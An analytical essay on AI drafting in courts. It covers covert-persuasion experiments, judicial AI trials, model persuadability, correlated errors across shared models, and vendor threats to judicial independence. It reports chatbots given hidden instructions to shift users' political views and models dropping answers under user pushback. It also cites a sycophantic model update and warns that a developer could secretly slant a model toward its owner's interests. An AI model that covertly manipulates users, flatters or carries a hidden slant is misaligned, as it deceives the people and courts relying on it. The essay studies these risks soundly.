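In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This group's views shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group's views shifted by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much, after one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

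The hidden persuasion had few chances to work, since 40 percent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. This is reassuring if the worry is that a vendor will try to change the public's politics, but less so for courts, where a clerk who asks for an order on the tenant's request will always get text about that request.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to drafting. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which in some cases had hidden instructions to present social media favorably. Views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, similar to Jakesch and colleagues' result, and some of the shift remained three weeks later.

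The participants in these experiments were all members of the public, and most were giving opinions on social or political issues. A judge has legal training and two opposing briefs, and she knows that an appeals court may read her reasons. The slants in the experiments were also probably stronger than those in a legal product would be. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that interactive suggestions in the Williams-Ceci study shifted views more than the same arguments in a fixed list. A finished draft might therefore have less influence than autocomplete, but it also contains a complete answer, while the participants still had to write their own.

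### Experiments with judges and law students

The largest experiment on judges' use of generative AI took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani cases and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the control group got only the general course.

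District courts where about a fifth of the judges had the tool and the specific training resolved 6.3 percent more cases than they otherwise would have, and the rate of appeals did not rise. To check quality, the researchers used an AI grader to compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better about 59 percent of the time for judges with the tool and specific training, and 42 percent for the control group. The grader's choices matched those of two Pakistani lawyers in about 71 percent of the pairs the lawyers checked.

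These results are evidence against the fear that AI help makes rulings worse overall, but they are weaker evidence about whether it changes who wins. Mehmood and colleagues looked for bias involving gender and religion and found little, but their measures wouldn't detect a shift toward landlords, for example. They also counted only appeals within the trial courts, because rulings from higher courts can take years. All 1,377 judges with access used the same developer's models, the same hidden system prompt and a search that returned ten passages per question, so any gap in the tool's coverage could have affected many courts at once.

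Older experiments tested how judges respond to risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. In a randomized trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who received a score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't receive one. Judges may have followed many recommendations because they already agreed with them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance on scores, and cite a Virginia study in which the scores' influence declined over time.

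However, *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a second randomized trial, in Polk County, Iowa, where the score did change judges' decisions. Some became more lenient and others harsher.

The best evidence that judges don't simply do what a machine recommends comes from risk scores, which have had only a modest effect on their decisions. Drafts may have a larger effect, because a judge who rejects a draft order has to replace its reasons, while she can ignore a score without any extra work.

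In their own experiment, which involved work more like a clerk's, Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students find passages in legal complaints and judge how good the complaints were. Some students got a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, or both. The summaries made no difference to any measure of performance. Highlighting alone cut the time by 30 percent with no loss of quality. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters. The students had the complaints in front of them and the summaries were not deliberately slanted, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reader would resist a misleading summary.

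### Whether human review is enough

Most court policies address these concerns by having a human make the final decision and remain responsible for it. The losing party then knows whom to hold accountable, but the draft may still have changed the judge's decision.

A human's presence can also make weak review look better than it is. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 people evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. Overall, the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though among Black liberals it only narrowed. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing," in which token oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate. A court therefore can't count on public complaints to reveal that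 its judges have stopped reviewing drafts properly.

Effective review takes time. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the slant's effect on people's writing was about half as large among those who spent four to six minutes as among those who finished in under 160 seconds. Some effect remained even among the slower writers, who may have been more careful people anyway. In Pakistan, judges with JudgeGPT did not report longer hours, so the extra cases probably left less time for each one. That may be worthwhile for a court with a large backlog, but the time AI saves won't necessarily go into checking its work.

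Better software could speed up the checking. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier test in which two legal specialists reviewed AI summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words that most influenced a summary, the average review took 83 seconds instead of 148. The specialists also trusted the summaries more, which helps only if they still catch the mistakes.

A reviewer also needs knowledge that didn't come from the draft. Someone who knows eviction law would ask why the tenant missed the hearing, even if the draft didn't mention it, but a new clerk might not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail decisions by 62 judges, a minority of whom made better decisions than an algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances.

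The same study suggests that rejecting a machine's recommendation helps only if the judge has a better basis for the decision. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial.

Judges Neals and Wingate both said their faulty orders went out before the usual review, so the orders are little evidence of how well that review works. A court could learn more by putting known omissions into test drafts and counting how many its judges and clerks find.

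### Deciding first and drafting afterward

As a safeguard, some judges who have experimented with AI for drafting opinions used it only after independently deciding the case. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports this practice from 13 interviews that the National Center for State Courts conducted in October and November 2025. Several judges compared the tool to a judicial intern and said they gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. Several also avoided it for legal research because checking the output took up the time it saved.

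Xavier Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the Northwestern survey, works in a similar way. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that he sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided, in areas of law he knows well. But he also uses it earlier, to build a timeline of the case, suggest questions for the lawyers and identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge who is testing Learned Hand, asks it which authorities control an issue.

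Both judges say they don't rely on AI to decide. But a model may already have helped choose the facts and cases they have in mind when they decide. A timeline that left out the tenant's hospital stay could affect the ruling before the judge had asked for a draft.

It is hard to tell how common the decide-first practice is, because the 13 judges described their own behavior and the interviews were a joint project with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of a company that sells AI to courts. The chat logs from Pakistan are better evidence of what judges do, at least there. In about a fifth of the prompts, the judge appeared to have already reached a conclusion and asked JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, judges delegated more of the judging, for instance by asking for the right decision or requesting an order while providing little input. Most of the rest asked for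 explanations of law or procedure. Training in the tool seemed to encourage judges to decide first, so courts may be able to teach the habit.

An experiment outside law suggests that making a decision before seeing an AI's answer only partly protects against the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. This is only a rough guide to how judges would respond, since a judge who has read two briefs is probably more committed to her view than someone who has glanced at some faces.

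If the judge instead tells the model what she has decided, it will usually write what she asks for. Writing reasons is one way that judges test a decision. Sometimes a judge finds that an opinion "won't write" because the cases don't support the result or an awkward fact gets in the way. A model can write equally fluent reasons for denying or granting the tenant's request, so the judge may never notice these problems. Tom Martin makes a related point about lawyers, saying that their most important thinking happened at the blank page.

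After a judge decides who wins, much of the legal reasoning is still open. Suppose she decides to reopen the tenant's case. The draft could say that any medical emergency excuses a missed hearing, or that this one did because the tenant called the court the next morning. Either version helps this tenant, but if an appeals court adopted one of them, it could determine whether later tenants win or lose. A vendor could influence legal reasoning through that choice of wording even if the judge decided the result entirely on her own.

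Deciding first therefore probably removes much of a draft's influence over who wins, as long as the judge has read the briefs and the important parts of the record herself. It removes less of the draft's influence over the reasons. Science News reports that Naaman, in his own writing, turns to AI only after he has written down his thoughts. A judge could do the same by writing half a page with the result, the rule, the decisive facts and the loser's best argument before she opens the tool. Comparing the draft with her notes would make her more likely to notice a missing hospital record or a rule broader than she intended. The experiments with judges described here did not test this method, and it would use up some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

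## How models decide legal questions, and what happens when many courts share one

Judges can catch flaws in a draft more easily if they know what to look for. Experiments have begun to show how language models decide legal disputes and what they tend to miss. These tendencies matter more when many people share a model, because the same mistake can get past the lawyers, the trial judge and the appeals court in one case and then recur in many others. Researchers have measured shared mistakes mostly in exam questions and forecasts, so their effect on real rulings is still open to debate.

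### Precedent against sympathy

The researchers Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges a war crimes appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Some judges received an earlier decision that supported the conviction, and others received one that pointed toward reversal. Some read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, and others about an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal, a difference with no obvious bearing on the legal question. The judges were more lenient toward the remorseful defendant, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. When 91 law students decided the same appeal, they followed precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character.

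In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the judges' task and ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times. Its decisions resembled the students'. It upheld the conviction in 98 percent of runs when precedent supported that result and in about three-quarters when precedent supported reversing it. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The model differed most from the judges when precedent supported convicting the remorseful man. It upheld his conviction all 25 times, while about 40 percent of the judges did.

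Different instructions barely changed this. Posner and Saran told the model that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, but it mentioned the man's remorse in its opinions only to dismiss it. They also told it to reason as a legal realist, for whom morality and consequences can justify departing from a rule. It still upheld his conviction every time, but now gave policy arguments for doing so.

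GPT-4o is several generations old, and it worked from its own summaries of the longest documents because the full texts were too long for it. Posner and Saran therefore repeated the experiment with newer models, which have since been superseded too. In 12 of the 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read all the documents in full, was further from the judges than GPT-4o had been.

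*Silicon Formalism* used a more ordinary case for the comparison with GPT-5. A woman badly hurt in a car accident sues the friend who was driving. Kansas law would cap her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska law would give her the full $750,000. In some versions the case is in Wyoming, where courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* takes that to be the state where both friends lived.

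The 61 federal judges who took part reached the expected answer 52 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro, from a different company, gave exactly the same answers.

This doesn't prove that the models judged better. South Dakota's standard lets a court consider other connections, so a judge who chose the law of the accident state wasn't necessarily wrong. The judges also seemed reluctant to apply the cap, applying it 31 percent of the time although the expected answers called for it in 46 percent of their cases. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down as a violation of the right to a jury trial. Reluctance to apply a rule can be an early sign that something is wrong with it, and GPT-5's answers showed none, though the experiment doesn't show that the judges anticipated the ruling.

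An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, chose the law of the friends' home state every time, which made it right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A Wyoming judge who tested it by asking the same question ten times would have received the same wrong answer each time and taken that consistency as a sign of reliability.

### How arguments sway a model

Those experiments kept the quality of the lawyers' arguments fixed. In real cases, one side often has a better lawyer, and a judge has to be open to good arguments without simply rewarding the better advocate.

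Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, all of which had split the real judges. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. 20 model configurations then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so the merits of the cases should have canceled out, and each advocate would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

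The stronger advocate won roughly 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on which model was deciding. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won 63 to 90 percent of the time. For the larger commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, all since superseded), that range was 66 to 79 percent. Suttle and Lillis didn't have human judges decide the same trials, so the figures can't show whether models are easier to sway than people. They did have two law graduates compare pairs of arguments. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o as the worst advocate, but it was consistently the least persuasive to the models that decided the cases, so their decisions probably depended on something the graduates didn't value.

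The order of the arguments can also affect the outcome, which is harder to defend. When Suttle and Lillis reversed only the order, the winner changed in 11 to 18 percent of trials with the larger commercial models and in 58 percent with the least stable small model. A clerk could therefore get a different recommendation depending on whether she uploads the employer's brief or the worker's first.

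Arguing with the model in a chat can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its initial answer in 11 to 18 percent of trials when a fresh prompt contained the facts and an argument for the other side, and in 55 to 66 percent when the prompt showed its first answer followed by a user's argument against it. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in the chat than in the fresh prompt. When a judge tests a recommendation by arguing against it, the model's reply may therefore depend more on how it handles disagreement than on the strength of her argument.

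### What models miss in court work

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests models on four tasks from Korean courts: summarizing decisions, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and analyzing evidence. In each of its 1,414 items, the model reads a legal text and a statement about it, such as a proposed summary, and judges whether the statement is correct. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the answers.

The best of the 13 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 0.835 out of 1 overall. It was good at rejecting invented material (0.933) but poor at detecting important omissions (0.533), where its score was close to what guessing would achieve if right and wrong statements were equally common. Omission was also the weakest area on average, and the worst results came from omissions in lists of precedents. In one case, a small model accepted a summary that correctly said a contract was void because a party lacked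 the capacity to make decisions, but left out why the Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning.

The draft in the overtime case had the same fault. The test may make current models look worse than they are. GPT-5.4 has been superseded, most of the other models were small, and all of them had to answer within 64 tokens (a few dozen words), which left little room to reason. Checking an existing summary is also a different task from writing one. But the pattern is still useful to a court, because checking citations catches the errors that the better models already handle well.

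To test whether AI models could write a judgment, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave three of them the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber (*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, 2025). The chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its candidates must take a multiple-choice test and draft a ruling. The models had the same time limits as candidates, with access to statutes and past rulings. On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 got 74 percent and the Polish model Bielik got 70 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet got 40 percent, partly because usage limits kept it from answering 20 of the 50 questions.

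None of the models passed the written part, which required 50 points out of 100. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and all three got zero for their use of legal provisions. When the team had GPT-4o grade the same rulings against the official criteria, it gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 each for legal provisions.

GPT-4o overrated other developers' models as much as OpenAI's, so a bias toward its own family doesn't explain the result. Karp and colleagues note that GPT-4.1's ruling looked almost like a professional one at first glance, and polished writing may have misled the grader too. All four models are now outdated, and newer ones would probably do better on both tasks. The exam is still a clear example of one model missing another's errors.

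### When two reviewers miss the same error

Repeated checking by clerks, judges and appeals courts works well if they tend to miss different things.

Suppose two reviewers each miss an error with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p* × *p*. If their misses have correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always miss the same errors, the probability becomes:

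*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The second part comes from the reviewers' shared blind spots. When *r* = 1, the whole expression equals *p*, so the second reviewer doesn't help. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any court.

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss | Errors that survive, per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 |
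| 5% | 1 | 5% | 500 |
| 2.5% | 0.6 | 1.5% | about 150 |
| 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.24% | 24 |

Suppose two reviewers each miss 5 percent of errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer misses 62 percent of the errors that the first missed, and about 12 times as many errors get past both as when their mistakes are unrelated. If each reviewer's miss rate is halved but the correlation stays the same, about six times as many errors still get past both as with two reviewers who each miss 5 percent and whose mistakes are unrelated.

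The last row, however, shows that if a shared model cut each reviewer's error rate to 0.4 percent, the two reviewers together would do as well as the independent pair. A court therefore can't reject a shared model merely because its users make similar mistakes. It has to know both how similar the mistakes are and how accurate the model is.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic in at least one field. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that when copies of the same model forecast the same events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten trading together did slightly worse than one alone. In a court, the reviewers would be people using a model, and their own reading should make their mistakes less alike.

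### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan modeled this formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their model, a shared system can look like the best choice to each institution and still leave everyone worse off than independent, less consistent methods would. This can happen because each institution considers the gain in its own accuracy but not the loss of variety across the group.

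Courts could easily face the same incentives. It is sensible for each court to pick the most accurate research tool, even if other courts have picked the same one. Thomson Reuters' lead in the Northwestern survey could have come from separate choices like these.

Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument in 2022 to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), they were concerned that a shared base model carries its biases into every product built on it. Language models' answers vary with the prompt and with chance, so *The Oracle's Fingerprint* goes too far when it describes the errors of institutions that share a model as perfectly correlated. The forecasting copies fell well short of a perfect correlation.

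Much of this theory concerns hiring, where one flawed algorithm can shut an applicant out of every job. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with real résumés. Twenty employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead chosen applicants independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the difference is legitimate, since weak applicants should do badly everywhere.

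The comparison with hiring is imperfect because a litigant can't take her case to twenty courts. But she does get several chances within one case, since her lawyer, the trial judge and the appeals court can each notice the argument that should win. If they all rely on the same model, they could all miss it. Peng and Garg, however, argue that monoculture can help applicants on average, while making outcomes riskier for some of them.

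### Whether a different vendor's model makes different mistakes

Kim and colleagues' main study suggests that buying a second tool from another company would protect a court from shared errors less than one might expect. On one leaderboard, covering 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

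Models from the same company made slightly more similar errors. After allowing for other measured differences, sharing a company accounted for about 2 percentage points of agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A court that compared their answers to catch errors would have seen almost no disagreement on those questions.

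More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. The models in the study are old, and this finding suggests that today's could be more alike. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave identical answers in the car accident case, but those answers matched the expected ones, so they don't show whether the two models would make the same mistakes.

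In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute how much such figures prove, because some questions are harder than others. One of them worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and another helped found the theory. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on about 68 questions. But if 80 of the questions are easy and 20 are very hard, both models could get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong, matching on all 100, even if they shared only an ordinary level of ability.

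When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They then showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they compared OpenAI's models only with one another, the models didn't look unusually alike, because a question they all missed counted as hard. The similarity emerged when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which had answered those questions correctly. They conclude that any measurement of monoculture depends on what one compares the models with.

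It makes little difference to a litigant whether two reviewers missed an error in her case because they used the same model or because the error was hard to see, and the formula counts both. But the remedy depends on the cause. A human reader or a different model might catch errors that come from a weakness the models share. If the question is hard, changing vendors won't help much, and the court needs more time or expertise.

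Studies of legal judgment also suggest that models answer alike. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that people disagree with one another much more than models do, even across different model families, settings and prompt wordings. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people with models on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a test that courts often apply. The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the questions, although the gap between the two sets of answers was very large on only four.

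*Magis-Bench* (2026) had four models from three companies grade other models' answers to magistrate-level tasks. The four graders' rankings were almost identical, with an agreement score of 0.984 out of 1. The graders may all have recognized good legal work or may just have similar preferences. The Polish examiners' very different grades are a reason not to assume that the models recognized good work.

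Some evidence points the other way. *Silicon Formalism* describes work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which older models decided the same hypothetical disputes repeatedly, and some gave inconsistent answers on up to half of them. This variation is no use to a court. Judges who disagree give reasons that others can weigh, but when a model changes its answer from one run to the next, the change may be due only to chance.

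### One model for the lawyers, the trial judge and the appeals court

Suppose everyone in the overtime case uses the same model, and it tends to find the rulings that require a worker to name a specific week. The employer's lawyer asks for cases that support dismissal and gets those rulings. The worker's lawyer asks for cases against dismissal, which may bring up the other line of rulings. If it does, both lines appear in the briefs, and the judge can read both even if the model returns only one line to her.

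Opposing lawyers therefore offer some protection even when they share a model, because they give it opposite instructions. There is a rough parallel in the forecasting study, where researchers told some copies of a model to bet against the truth. Those copies' errors no longer matched the others' and had a correlation of −0.33 with them. A lawyer who asks the model to find weaknesses in her opponent's brief also pushes it away from its usual answer, though more mildly.

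The protection is weakest when a party makes no argument. A worker without a lawyer may not know that the other line of rulings exists. The trial judge's clerk and the appeals court's staff are both likely to ask the model a neutral question, such as whether the complaint contains enough detail. If both get the same one-sided answer, the appeals court will treat the trial ruling as confirmation of its own research. Lawyers don't always provide the check either, as in the canceled Mississippi trial where both sides cited fake cases.

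A shared model also lets lawyers test their briefs before filing. A large firm that knows which model a court uses could try fifty versions of a brief on it and file the one that wins most often. Suttle and Lillis found differences between models that a firm could exploit. With Gemini 3 Pro, the side that made more arguments won about 43 to 45 percent of the time, while with the smaller of two Qwen models it won 57 to 59 percent. A firm facing a court that used Gemini might cut arguments from its brief for that reason alone. None of the studies described here reports a firm tailoring briefs to a court's model, and doing so would be much less useful if the judge read the briefs herself.

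### Why disagreement between courts matters

American law often develops through disagreement between courts. A federal appeals court's rulings generally bind only the lower courts under it, so two appeals courts can read the same statute differently for years. Lawyers call this a circuit split. The US Supreme Court often waits for a split before taking up a question, because by then several groups of judges have explained their reasoning and the practical results of each reading are becoming clear.

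In the overtime case, one group of judges might find that requiring a specific week ends hopeless lawsuits early, while another might find that it mostly defeats workers whose employers kept the time records. A higher court can learn from both. If a shared model had led nearly every trial judge to require a specific week, the higher court would have many rulings in favor of the requirement and hardly any reasoning against it.

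The length of that list would also mislead, because an appeals court might reasonably treat ten rulings as ten judges' opinions. If the judges had all relied on one model, and their conclusions were as closely related as the errors of the ten forecasting copies, the rulings would amount to little more than one opinion. The search tools would then find more rulings on the same side, and later models might train on them, strengthening the original tendency.

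*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related argument about how courts interpret individual words, such as whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has used ChatGPT to explore the meanings of "landscaping" and "physically restrained." A model may present one reading as though it were a fact about the language and neglect the rival reading at issue in the case. If many courts ask the same model, they could stop considering the rival reading before any judge has rejected it.

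The leading models in Suttle and Lillis's tests seem to take sides on open questions. Each significantly favored one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, although the real judges had disagreed about every case. Better arguments could still change the result, so a shared model wouldn't end all disagreement.

Legislatures could lose variety in a similar way. US states often try different solutions to a problem and copy the ones that work. If drafters in twenty states ask the same model for a bill on sick leave, they may all get the same definition of a small employer, along with any gap in it. Uniform wording would help companies that operate in several states, but no state would have tried a different definition.

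These effects on the law are predictions. The experiments show that models can be consistent, persuadable and similar to one another, but they didn't measure whether courts that use AI have started to disagree less.

### The case for consistency

People in the same situation should get the same result, but human judges often treat them differently. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) quotes an analysis from more than fifty years ago, which found that criminal sentences varied widely because of differences among judges, not among defendants or crimes. That analysis led to sentencing guidelines, which courts still apply unevenly. *The Judge Variable* (2025) cites the view that such inconsistency erodes public trust. In the car accident experiment, the judges followed the expected rule only about half the time. In the war crimes experiment, roughly one in ten judges wrote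 reasons that contradicted their decision.

Some of this variation is luck rather than valuable debate, as when a tenant's case depends on which judge she gets. That kind of variation doesn't usefully develop the law, and many litigants would be better off if a shared model reduced it.

Judges also share many influences already. Most American lawyers attended similar law schools and use Westlaw or Lexis, whose search rankings influence which cases they read, and lower courts have to follow higher ones. If one database can serve most of the country's courts without ending disagreement among them, a model might too. But the comparison is limited, because a model can give two judges the same conclusion and reasons as well as the same cases, while a database leaves them to reach their own conclusions.

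Precedent makes courts consistent through published decisions that can be challenged. A higher court gives its reasons, the parties can argue that it was wrong, and a later court can openly overrule it. When a shared model leads many judges to the same answer, there may be no such decision to challenge. The consistency can also end without warning if the model changes. In the car accident case, GPT-4o reached the expected answer 90 percent of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 only 50 percent, so a court that switched from one to the other would have got very different results from the same vendor.

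The value of consistency depends on whether the law is settled. Every court should enforce a deadline that the Supreme Court has already interpreted, and a model that helps courts do so is useful. On a question that higher courts haven't answered, early agreement can keep courts from finding the better answer.

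## Independence of courts and legislatures from their AI supplier

Even if its drafts contained no errors, a vendor could influence a court's rulings, stop the court's work by withdrawing a product, or learn of a decision before the parties do. Lawyers treat these risks as questions of independence.

### What independence requires

The United Nations' 1985 Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary require judges to decide cases free of improper influence "from any quarter or for any reason," which covers a software company as well as a government minister. Satterthwaite (2025), writing as the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, applies this rule to AI in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*.

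The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most countries have joined, gives people a right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The UN committee that interprets the treaty considers this right absolute, so a backlog or a tight budget doesn't excuse a court's lack of independence. A judge must also appear impartial to a reasonable observer.

The Bangalore Principles, an international code of judicial conduct from the early 2000s, cover both individual and institutional independence. In *Without Fear or Favour*, Sharp (2026), who heads the King's Bench Division of the High Court in England and Wales, quotes the official commentary on the principles. There, a chief justice of Australia described independence from the government as central but "no longer the only independence that is relevant."

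Individual independence concerns one judge in one case. In the eviction case described earlier, a judge who reads the whole file and writes her own reasons is independent, whatever software her colleagues use. Institutional independence is the court's freedom, as a body, to run its own work. If her court keeps all its files and drafts in one vendor's system and can't afford to leave when the price doubles, it has lost some institutional independence, even though her ruling is her own. A court with excellent contracts could keep its institutional independence and still have a judge who lacks individual independence because she signs slanted drafts without reading them.

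Legislatures need a different kind of independence. The separation of powers keeps the executive and the courts from running a legislature's business. For example, the US Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own rules and protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate. Lawmakers don't have to be impartial and may take ideas and wording from anyone, so a slanted draft bill doesn't violate a lawmaker's duty the way a slanted draft order could violate a judge's. It becomes a problem if the lawmaker doesn't know about the slant, or if the legislature can't do its work without a company's cooperation.

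Courts can be independent and still rely on suppliers. Judges depend on legislatures for their salaries and on publishers for their law books, and the law protects them from some of the pressure this creates. The US Constitution forbids Congress from cutting a sitting federal judge's pay, and Sharp traces English judges' security in office to the Act of Settlement of 1701. These protections apply whether or not anyone has tried to influence a ruling. Courts may therefore also need protection from AI vendors, even though there is no known case of a vendor steering a court.

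### The argument that a vendor threatens independence

Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, make much of this argument about judges who ask a chatbot what a word in a statute means. Applied to drafting, it has four premises:

1. The vendor controls the tendencies of the model's drafts.
2. Drafts affect what courts and legislatures decide.
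3. The institution can't inspect the model or refuse changes to it.
4. The vendor has its own interests in the law, or others can put pressure on it.

If all four are true, a vendor could influence the law and might have a reason to, but that doesn't show that any vendor has done so.

#### Control over the drafts

The edits to Grok and the sycophantic GPT-4o update are good evidence that companies, and individuals inside them, can change a model's tendencies quickly. They are weaker evidence that companies can control those changes precisely, because OpenAI didn't intend the sycophancy and didn't notice it before release. A company that tried to make its model favor one reading of a tax statute might also cause odd answers elsewhere that revealed the attempt.

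Curl and colleagues think a developer could train a model to interpret laws and contracts in favor of its owner's businesses without being detected. Users detected both edits to Grok, but those were crude, and others may have gone unnoticed.

#### Effects on decisions

Slanted suggestions have modestly shifted people's views in several experiments, but few have tested judges with full drafts. Slanted drafts are more likely to affect the reasons in a ruling than who wins.

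Satterthwaite doubts that courts can separate tools that assist judges from tools that influence them. She points out that software asked only to make a judgment clearer may change its legal meaning. Suppose a judge writes that a landlord "may not" enter without notice "except in an emergency," and the software moves the exception into a separate sentence about repairs. Although the judge decided the case herself, the edit would change the rule for later tenants.

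#### Inspecting the model and refusing changes

How far a court can inspect a model or refuse changes depends heavily on its contract. A judge with a personal chatbot account has almost no say. A large court system has more bargaining power, but outsiders often can't tell how it has used that power. In April 2025, Thomson Reuters announced a multiyear contract with the US federal courts, including the Supreme Court, in *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel* (2025). The contract has options for more than 25,000 legal professionals. The company didn't disclose the terms, so the public doesn't know whether the courts may test the underlying models, keep an old version or reject an update.

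The contract also covers federal public defenders, so in some criminal cases one company supplies research tools to both the judge and the defense.

Satterthwaite adds that companies may withhold information about how they trained a model by calling it a trade secret. She also questions the usual response, that judges can verify the output. A judge can't see whether flawed training data influenced an answer, and a judge who repeats all the work saves no time by using the tool.

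Judges can't look inside a law clerk's head any more than they can look inside a model. Curl and colleagues answer that a judge vets, hires and employs her clerks, while a company controls the model and can alter it at any time. They think most judges would be unhappy to find their clerks taking instructions from OpenAI, even if the clerks had shown no bias toward the company. This is a good way to distinguish a model from a clerk, but it works less well for Westlaw's ordinary search, which a private company has also controlled for decades. A model differs from that search in degree, since a search engine returns cases and a model also writes the reasoning.

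#### Interests and pressure

Above the Law, a legal news site, summarizes a UNESCO publication as warning that the technology belongs to private companies with little concern for judicial independence. That may be too harsh on companies that sell to courts, because they would lose customers if they became known for bias. In *Is CoCounsel Legal a tool for judges?*, Thomson Reuters tells judges that its product helps them work faster without affecting their independence. This is marketing, but the risk of losing customers gives the company a reason to make it true.

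It is easier to show that vendors have a stake in the law. They appear in court as parties, and they lobby legislatures.

Sharp fears "a gradual drift" toward standard summaries and eventually standard outcomes if courts come to depend on a few proprietary systems that companies update invisibly. She calls this system capture. It doesn't require a vendor with bad motives, so a contract that forbade political tampering wouldn't prevent it.

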